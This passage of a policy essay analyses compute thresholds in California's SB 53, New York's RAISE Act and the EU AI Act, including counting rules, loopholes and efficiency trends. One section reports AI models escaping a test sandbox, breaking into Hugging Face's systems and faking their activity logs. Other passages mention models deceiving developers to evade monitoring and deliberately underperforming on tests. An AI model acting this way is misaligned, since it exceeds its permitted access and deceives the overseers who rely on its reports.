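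Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes him as agreeing that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanting a policy informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". A year later he signed a bill with the same 10^26 threshold, so the threshold alone cannot have been the reason for his veto.

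### What SB 53 defines before it counts

That bill was SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure. Developers of frontier models must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore applies only to AI models that qualify as foundation models, which are trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and built so that people can adapt them to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The statute defines an AI model as a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs", which is nearly the same wording as the EU AI Act's definition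 of an AI system.

California has therefore adopted the wording that makes it so hard to say whether a regression is AI, but the threshold makes this almost harmless. No employer's regression comes anywhere near 10^26 operations, so nobody has to decide whether it infers. The verbal definitions matter only for very large computations, where they exclude some that the legislature had no reason to cover. For example, they exclude climate simulations, which may use an enormous number of operations, because nobody trains them on a broad data set. A company that kept retraining its ad selection system might eventually pass 10^26 operations, but the definitions would exclude that system because it could not do much else.

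Large specialised models would be harder to classify. Suppose a carmaker used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a driving model on video from millions of journeys. The data would be varied but limited to driving, and engineers might be able to adapt the model to delivery robots or drones. The statute contains no test of how broad the data must be or how distinctive the tasks must be. This matters little while the largest training runs mostly produce general models that can write, code and answer questions, but the definition would be harder to apply if more of those runs produced specialised models.

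The definition of a "frontier developer" includes anyone who has started training a frontier model and intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that plans a run of 2 × 10^26 operations therefore has a frontier developer's duties as soon as training starts, before the count passes 10^26.

### What counts as training compute

SB 53 counts the operations a developer uses to train a model in the first place, and also those it uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" to an earlier foundation model. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, estimates of training compute are usually narrower and include only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data.

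The difference can determine whether the law applies. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the usual estimate is below the threshold, but the statutory total is 1.1 × 10^26. A narrower count would have given developers a reason to shift work from pre-training to later stages.

The statute does not mention synthetic data, which is material that a model generates for use in training. The EU AI Act counts the computing used to generate it. If a model with 1 trillion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens, at about 2 operations per parameter per token, it uses 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of California's threshold. A Californian developer could argue that this is preparation for training, not training itself. But a model also generates its own trial answers during reinforcement learning, and that computing probably counts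 because the statute names reinforcement learning, so very similar work could count or not depending on what the developer calls it.

It is also uncertain whether computation from failed runs counts toward the threshold. The statute refers to "the original training run", in the singular, which suggests that small experiments and abandoned attempts do not count. That seems reasonable, because an abandoned model's parameters do not end up in the finished one. If a run goes wrong after a month and engineers restart it from a copy saved in the second week, it is less clear whether the discarded two weeks count. The finished model contains nothing from those weeks, but the developer may regard the whole effort as one run.

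The most difficult case is a model built on another company's model. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The resulting model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations in total, so it appears to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and neither company has. On this reading, the model has no frontier developer, so nobody has to report anything.

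If one instead attributed the original training run to whoever modifies the model, a student who spent $200 fine-tuning a published model already above 10^26 operations might become a frontier developer, which the legislature surely did not intend. SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuning was complex, but it largely avoided this choice.

LawAI's article adds that the industry has no standard for measuring or reporting compute, and warns that companies might find "creative ways" to account for it. A one-page regulation could close most of these gaps, but until then, developers near the threshold have a strong reason to interpret the statute in their own favour.

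### How the texts changed

As it stood in July 2025, SB 53 defined a "large developer" as a person who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The developer's duties extended to its other foundation models. It could leave some models out of its safety protocol, but had to explain why they posed no material catastrophic risk. The state's Attorney General could redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027.

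By September the legislature had removed both features. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists them among changes made to address opponents' concerns, along with dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The first change considerably narrowed the reporting requirement. The July text would have required a company with one enormous model to publish a report on a smaller model distilled from it, but the final text requires one only if the smaller model also exceeds 10^26 operations. Developers are only encouraged to report safety incidents involving models below the threshold. In the statute's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models "behind the frontier" may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, but it left them for later legislation. Capable models have since appeared below the threshold.

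New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, began with broader coverage of distilled models. The original bill, published by the New York State Senate, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a distilled model had to cost more than $5 million in computing to be covered. At Clark's prices, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, far below the main threshold.

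The $5 million minimum was sensible because a cheap experiment might otherwise have brought a company under the law. A commenter on *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagined a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models and whose intern then distilled a large published model for a couple of hundred dollars.

On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed amendments she had negotiated with the legislature, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the original text and adopted California's definitions almost word for word. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes this as conforming to California's choice of models. Dropping the $100 million test widened the law, which now covers the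 $69 million run in Clark's example. The amendments also narrowed the law by removing the distillation clause, the only provision in these state laws aimed directly at that loophole.

| Text | Models covered | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Commerce Department |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 and $100 million, or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 and more than $10 million | A state agency, from 2027 |
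| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Foundation models of any developer that had trained one above 10^26 | Attorney General, from 2027 |
| SB 53, as enacted | Foundation models above 10^26 | Legislature |
| RAISE Act, original text | More than 10^26 and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | Legislature |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Foundation models above 10^26 | Legislature |

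Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which uses California's threshold, as the Center for Data Innovation reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer can therefore count its training operations once for all three states.

### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the threshold and send recommendations to the legislature every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027. The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. It can only advise, so the figure stays at 10^26 until legislators pass another law. In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will recommend changes each year from 2028. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulators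 can also make rules on implementation. Such rules might settle whether synthetic data counts, but the 10^26 figure is set in the statute.

The California department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, as well as comments from academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated it is to determine coverage, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

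These last criteria favour a count of operations. Developers plan their computing budgets in advance, and cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, which an auditor can convert into an estimate of operations. Verification is harder when a developer owns its data centre, because there is no independent bill to inspect. A test of capabilities does badly on early determination, because nobody can test a model before it exists. New York City's hiring law would fail on verification, because outsiders cannot see how much weight a recruiter gives a score.

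The review's purpose could justify either raising or lowering the threshold. The statute directs the department to keep the term "frontier model" applied to models at the frontier. The Center for Data Innovation cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Covering only the leading models would therefore mean raising the threshold, but covering models that could cause a catastrophe may require lowering it, since developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. GAO criticised the supercomputer limits for following the market without an assessment of which machines were dangerous, and a threshold that only follows the frontier would deserve the same criticism.

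### The case for a first filter

LawAI's article defends thresholds only as a first step. A count of operations identifies a small group of models that deserve attention, and capability tests then show which of them need precautions. The count suits this first step because it correlates with capability, is available in advance and is hard to reduce without making the model worse. A threshold also spares most small companies and universities, which cannot afford such large training runs.

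The article gives several reasons not to rely on tests alone, although doing so would be more direct. Evaluators use different tests and may reach different conclusions. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but showing that a model lacks one is much harder. Developers could train a model to do badly on a known test. Thorough testing is also expensive, so requiring it of everyone would burden the small developers that a threshold exempts.

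The article acknowledges that some dangerous models need little computing power. When researchers reversed the aim of MegaSyn, a drug-design program, so that it looked for toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. A threshold near 10^26 operations would not cover a program like that.

SB 53 roughly follows this two-stage design. The threshold determines which models are covered, and large developers must then explain how they assess whether those models have dangerous capabilities. This handles over-inclusion well, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some testing and paperwork. Under-inclusion is a bigger problem, because nobody has to test models below the threshold, so the state may never learn that one of them is dangerous.

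A compute threshold used as a first filter should allow for later improvements to a model, which is a reason to set it low. LawAI's article suggests a safety buffer because techniques applied after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. On that estimate, a model trained with between 3 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 operations might match an unenhanced model trained with 10^26. The case for a high threshold was stronger for SB 1047, which could have stopped a company from releasing its model. California kept the same number for a law that mainly requires disclosure, although a lower one would have meant some additional reports for developers to write and the state to read.

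## The EU's compute thresholds for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act has two compute thresholds for general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots. A model that generates language or images and took more than 10^23 operations to train is probably general-purpose, and its developer has to document it. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses "systemic risk". Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Developers can contest both classifications, which California's law does not allow.

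Legislators added the thresholds late. According to CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, they had built the Act around a definition of AI systems that did not depend on any particular technology, then added separate rules for models after ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations. CERRE considers the one-dimensional thresholds a significant departure from that approach. The definition in Article 3(1) still applies to AI systems, including a hiring tool built on one of these models.

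### 10^23 operations as an indication

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) replace this, for most purposes, with two simpler tests. Training must have used more than 10^23 operations, and the model must be able to generate text or speech, or turn written descriptions into images or video. Language matters most because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

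The figure is based on a recital that treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. The European Commission examined eight models of very roughly that size, which had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train. Slaughter and May notes that the Commission had first proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smallest models in its original sample, built by academic groups and research non-profits, were unrepresentative.

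By the usual approximation, a model with a billion parameters would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach 10^23 operations, which is more tokens than Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. One of the Commission's eight examples has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because its developer used only 3.3 trillion tokens. The same model can therefore be classified differently under the recital and the guidelines.

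This matters less than it might, because the figure is only an indication. The European Commission excludes narrow models above it and includes exceptionally versatile ones below it. The duties are also fairly light. Developers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and open-source developers are exempt from some of this. Heavier duties would have been hard on small companies, since 10^23 operations cost only about $69,000 at the prices in Clark's estimate.

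### Systemic risk above 10^25

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is legally classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

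The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were then developing. LawAI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the EU threshold, unlike the American one, covered a model already on sale.

The legal test compares a model with the best ones available, so a model can lose its high-impact status when competitors improve. This is an odd way to measure danger, because a model does not become safer when a rival releases a better one. The European Commission partly answers this objection by mentioning that society may adapt to more advanced models. A model that can find software flaws, for example, does less damage once companies have fixed them. It is harder to see how society would adapt to a model that helped people make biological weapons.

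### Which operations count

The Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. The European Commission generally wants developers to include all the computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, though it lists several exceptions:

| Use of computing | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Yes |
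| Training another model whose parameters the developer merges into this one or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the larger model from which a developer distils this one | No |
| Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and failed experiments | No |

This settles several questions that California's statute leaves open, but it also creates a new loophole. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, of which a larger model with 1 trillion active parameters generated 2.5 trillion:

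training the smaller model: 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24

generating the data: 2 × (1 × 10^12) × (2.5 × 10^12) = 5 × 10^24

The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the presumption applies even without counting the compute used to train the larger model. If the developer made the synthetic data public, the second figure would not count, and the smaller model would be well below the threshold. The Commission made this exception because developers may not be able to distinguish public synthetic data from other public data. That makes sense only for data somebody else made, since a developer knows which data it generated itself.

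Developers may choose their own estimation method if they judge it accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the permitted margin of error.

### Notifying the Commission and arguing back

Companies allocate computing capacity before a large training run, so the European Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before they start. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits and explain how they reached it. Otherwise, they must keep monitoring their use of computing power, since later training could take the model over the threshold.

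When it notifies the Commission, a developer may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. For example, a company that trains a mediocre model on poor data using 3 × 10^25 operations could submit test results, or forecasts if it has not finished training, to show that the model is well behind the best ones. The Commission would also consider how far the training compute exceeds the threshold. The company has to supply the evidence, which must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

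The European Commission treats a model with dangerous abilities as posing systemic risk even if its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests, because somebody has to keep checking that the safeguards work. A developer can submit arguments against this classification, but its duties continue until the Commission tells the developer that it has accepted them. The developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

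This procedure addresses over-inclusion, but a developer that wants to contest the presumption before training has to predict the capabilities of a model that nobody can test yet.

### Designating a model below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The first four are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the amount of computing used for training, and the kinds of input and output. Most of these also describe what goes into making a model, though the annex also refers to benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and to a model's reach.

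A developer takes on the additional duties when the Commission informs it that its model has been designated. It can ask for reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. If a developer fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can still designate the model and can fine the developer.

Designation allows the Act to cover models that distillation or better algorithms have made very capable with less training compute than its threshold. California has no equivalent, so its rules on frontier models don't cover a very capable model below the state's threshold.

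### Modifying somebody else's model

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the guidelines, such a company normally becomes the provider of the modified model, and takes on a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Suppose a health company adapts Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train:

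threshold for the modification: 3.8 × 10^25 / 3 ≈ 1.27 × 10^25

fine-tuning on a billion tokens: 6 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 2.4 × 10^21

The fine-tuning uses less than 0.01 per cent of the original compute, so the health company does not become a provider. To reach the threshold, it would have to train on about 5.2 trillion tokens, a third as many as Meta used. That training would cost about $9 million at Clark's prices. The company would then be the provider of a model presumed to pose systemic risk, and would have to notify the Commission and assess the risks itself. Its documentation would have to cover only the changes.

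If the health company could neither find out nor estimate the original compute, the European Commission would use a substitute threshold of a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For models without systemic risk, it would use a third of 10^23. Both can be far stricter than the real threshold, so companies have a reason to ask how much compute the original model used.

The European Commission uses a fraction because training a larger model on the same data takes proportionally more computing. A fixed number of operations would therefore be a stricter threshold for people who modify large models than for people who make similar changes to small ones.

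The rule leaves a small gap. If one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the threshold of 10^25. The second company is not a provider because it added less than a third of the original compute, and the first company's model is below the threshold. Neither company has the additional duties unless the Commission makes an exception or designates the model. This can happen only if the original model took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations, so the gap is much narrower than the similar one in California.

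A more serious objection is that compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that fine-tuning can add capabilities with far less compute than pre-training. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose judging a modification by how it changes the model's behaviour. That would be closer to the law's purpose, but a hospital's software supplier would have to run tests to learn whether it was a provider. Now it only has to divide the compute used for the modification by the compute used to train the original model. The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold of one third, but expects more to do so later.

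### A power the Commission has not used

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission's *General FAQ* also describes this as something it "must" do when technology requires it. The Commission makes the change by delegated act, a form of secondary law that lets it alter details of a statute without restarting the legislative process. The Center for Data Innovation prefers this arrangement to California's, where the yearly review produces only recommendations. The 10^23 figure is even easier to change because it appears only in guidelines, which the Commission can rewrite alone.

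There is no public sign that the Commission had changed the 10^25 threshold, or formally proposed to, by December 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026), based on an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

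The European Parliament and Council could also have changed the threshold in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, which amended other parts of the Act. But the European Commission's consolidated text of Article 51, which would mark any amendments, shows none and still gives the threshold as 10^25.

Legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023. If training compute had kept doubling every six months since then, a threshold that kept pace would now be about 6 × 10^26. The American government revised its supercomputer limits far more often, even though its instructions to keep up were much less explicit. The delay in updating the EU threshold is less harmful because developers of ordinary models can ask to be excused through rebuttal, but each must ask separately, whereas a single amendment would remove the need for any of them to ask.

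### Proposals to measure capability directly

In 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published six studies by outside experts on how to apply these rules. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) favour keeping the count of operations because they think every other measure available before deployment is worse. They recommend using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it regularly. They do not think it can track a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to reach that level. They also warn that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning while answering a question.

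A threshold that always selected the top 20 models would keep the regulator's work manageable, but GAO's criticism of the supercomputer limits would also apply to it.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, would use benchmarks instead. They collect the scores of more than 30 models on four tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. A statistical method called principal component analysis then finds the weights that best summarise how the models differ. In outline, each model gets one number:

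capability score = w₁ × (score on test 1) + w₂ × (score on test 2) + …

One proposal would treat a model as having high-impact capabilities if its score reaches that of a reference model. The proposal uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, as an example, but the authorities would choose the reference model. To limit costs, a model that does badly on one test would not have to take the others.

The method accounts for things that a count of operations misses, such as the quality of the training data. It relies on earlier research in which three underlying factors explained 97 per cent of the variation in models' scores, so a few tests may indicate general ability quite well. But they may reveal little about a particular danger. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that programming tests would be a poor measure of biological abilities. Developers could also deliberately make their models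 score low, though many would be reluctant to publish low scores that customers might see. The tests would need updating every six months, far more often than anyone has updated the compute threshold.

*A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* would replace the 10^23 indication with a generality score that combines measured abilities in four areas, including comprehension and logical reasoning. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study that would measure systemic risk by counting a model's users. Reach is easy to measure and clearly relevant to some harms, such as manipulation of the public. But nobody knows a model's reach before release, and the measure would miss a dangerous model with few users.

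### Who has to prove what

The EU's threshold should be more accurate than California's because rebuttal lets harmless models out of the rules and designation brings dangerous ones in. But to decide either kind of case, officials must judge whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, which is the judgement the threshold was supposed to spare them.

The threshold still helps by settling who has to act. Above 10^25, a developer is subject to the rules by default and has to produce evidence if it wants to leave. This is much better than New York City's hiring law, under which an employer could decide privately that it was not covered. Below 10^25, the Commission has to act. A model with high-impact capabilities falls under the rules in principle, whatever its training compute, but the Commission has not specified how to measure those capabilities. It also has to notice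 the model, gather evidence and designate it, although the developer had no duty to notify anyone. It is therefore harder for the EU to bring in a model that the threshold wrongly misses than to release one that it wrongly covers.

The Commission may not have the capacity to correct it often. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to models and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. But *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit with these powers had 36 staff. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had also lowered the priority of further rules on the criteria for designation.

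Outsiders cannot easily tell how these rules work in practice. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* reproduces the provision requiring the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to protecting trade secrets. No official list seems to have appeared by December 2026, and there is no confirmed public case of a notification, a successful rebuttal or a designation. An outsider who estimates that a model took 3 × 10^25 operations therefore cannot check whether its developer notified the Commission, persuaded it that the model posed no systemic risk, or did neither.

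## How capable models came to fall below the thresholds

Some of the most capable AI models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so California's law does not class them as frontier models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed in a December post that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

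McCandlish is well placed to know, whereas outsiders usually have to estimate these figures. But he gave no totals for individual models, so his post does not show whether they missed the threshold by a tenth or by a factor of ten. That matters for California's yearly review, since a threshold of 5 × 10^25 might cover all of these models or none of them. (Anthropic itself has proposed 10^25.)

The legislature expected any capable models that fell below the thresholds to come from smaller companies or to be behind the frontier, according to the findings in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). But Anthropic is one of the leading developers, and some of the models McCandlish described were at the frontier.

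### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

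The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the hearing, describes three tests that "threshold" could refer to: annual revenue above $500 million, training compute above 10^26 operations, and an incident that causes death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It does not say which test the break-in failed to meet.

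The escape most likely did not require a report because of how the law defines an incident. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The Office of Emergency Services similarly told Mission Local that the law does not aim to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident they are involved in. On that reasoning, a model trained with 10^27 operations could have done the same thing without its developer having to report it.

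At the hearing, however, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local takes her to mean the level of harm. If she meant training compute, her account conflicts with the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which reported in October 2025 that outside analysts put a few models above 10^26. Neither she nor the state's officials were quoted giving the training compute of the OpenAI models, so the compute threshold might have been a second reason the law did not apply.

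The news reports also simplify the law. KQED says that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, and Mission Local says that the law covers only incidents outside an evaluation. But the statute applies the exclusion to only one category of incident, in which a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. That category doesn't require anyone to be hurt, but the deception must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion covers only "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

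OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. After the hearing, the research nonprofit METR, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. The incident was therefore arguably reportable after all, although the developer would still have to accept that the deception showed a catastrophic risk. Legislators had narrowed the bill before it passed so that some types of incident count only if harm results, according to the California Assembly committee's analysis, and this made such arguments harder to win.

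Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. It defined safety incidents more broadly and would have required outside audits. But SB 1047 also applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, so his claim holds only if the models had passed both thresholds.

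When Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, he warned that focusing on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", according to KQED. McCandlish's disclosure supports his warning.

### Proposals to widen California's law

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company wants the law to cover frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. These incidents would include conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information.

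This would fix the problem that the Hugging Face incident exposed, since a developer's duty to act would no longer depend on someone being injured. It would do little about the problem McCandlish disclosed, because the request concerns "frontier models", which SB 53 defines as models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would have no new duties for a model trained with 8 × 10^25.

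California's own proposals may go further. On 18 November, the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by its Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies", with independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also recommends expanding incident reporting and letting the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency.

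Read literally, a rule covering "all AI companies" would remove the compute threshold, at least for the baseline standards. The state would also have to define "AI company", which is the difficulty that thresholds were meant to avoid. A company that sells a regression model for screening job applicants might qualify. The governor's announcement does not define the term. It also refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models", which suggests that some duties would still depend on a model's capabilities or size.

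The legislature has not acted on these recommendations. A Carnegie Endowment report published eight days earlier, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions California still has to make in carrying out SB 53.

### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations, such as better designs for a model or better methods of adjusting its parameters. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is a good example. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

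6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek's V3 was trained with less than a tenth of the 3.8 × 10^25 operations that Meta had used for its largest Llama 3 model, released five months earlier. Yet V3 did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. The comparison shows that models of similar ability can differ widely in the computation used to train them. One pair of models does not establish a trend, though, partly because Meta had deliberately chosen a simple design that uses every parameter on every token.

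For the general rate, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, cite earlier studies in which the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2 to 6 each year. If it falls by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

years = log 10 / log g

If efficiency triples every year, the number of operations needed for a given capability falls tenfold in 1 / 0.477, or about 2.1, years. A capability that first required 10^26 operations would then require 10^25, without any change in the law. The table shows how this time varies with the rate.

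| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 × | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 6 × | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.3 years |

President Biden's order introduced the 10^26 figure in October 2023, a little over three years before McCandlish's post. If efficiency tripled each year, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance would have fallen about thirtyfold in that time, or about ninefold if efficiency only doubled each year.

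These rates are uncertain. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months, or from 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year. The paper measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for skills such as hacking may have fallen at a different rate.

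The gains may also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations in small experiments and found that these explained only a small part of the total improvement. They attribute most of the improvement to changes whose benefits grow with scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. If they are right, the average rate of improvement overstates how quickly small developers have caught up.

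Both estimates describe a period when people did nearly all the research. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) discusses newer evidence that AI has greatly accelerated AI development at Anthropic, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. Faster research may not proportionally reduce the computing power needed for training, since developers may work on other improvements. But the acceleration is a reason to doubt that the older rates are still an upper limit.

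### Inference compute

A developer can also improve a model's performance after training, without adding to its training compute, by letting it use more computing power on each answer. The model may write out a longer chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best result.

Suppose that a model solves a hard problem in 5 per cent of its attempts. If the attempts are independent and a program can check each answer, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

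1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

That gives 5 per cent for one attempt, 64 per cent for 20 and more than 99 per cent for 100. These attempts take far less computing than a training run. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes, so a hundred attempts of 10,000 tokens each would take about 2 × 10^17 operations, or one fifty-millionth of 10^25.

The calculation depends on being able to recognise a correct answer. Software can often check a mathematical proof or a computer program, but it cannot reliably tell which of a hundred business plans is best. Repeated attempts also don't help with a problem the model can never solve. Returns diminish as well. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe a pattern in which each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying inference compute by the same factor, so if one tenfold increase adds ten percentage points,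 the next ten points take another tenfold increase. They note that extra inference can sometimes reduce accuracy.

Within those limits, the effect can be large. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that a small model with extra inference compute could outperform a model 14 times its size on problems where the small model already had some success. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 in a system that reasons at length. His figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

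IBM's Deep Blue chess computer is an older and more extreme case. According to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, it examined more than a hundred million positions per second. Its strength came almost entirely from computing done during play, so a threshold on training compute would have missed a machine that could beat the world champion.

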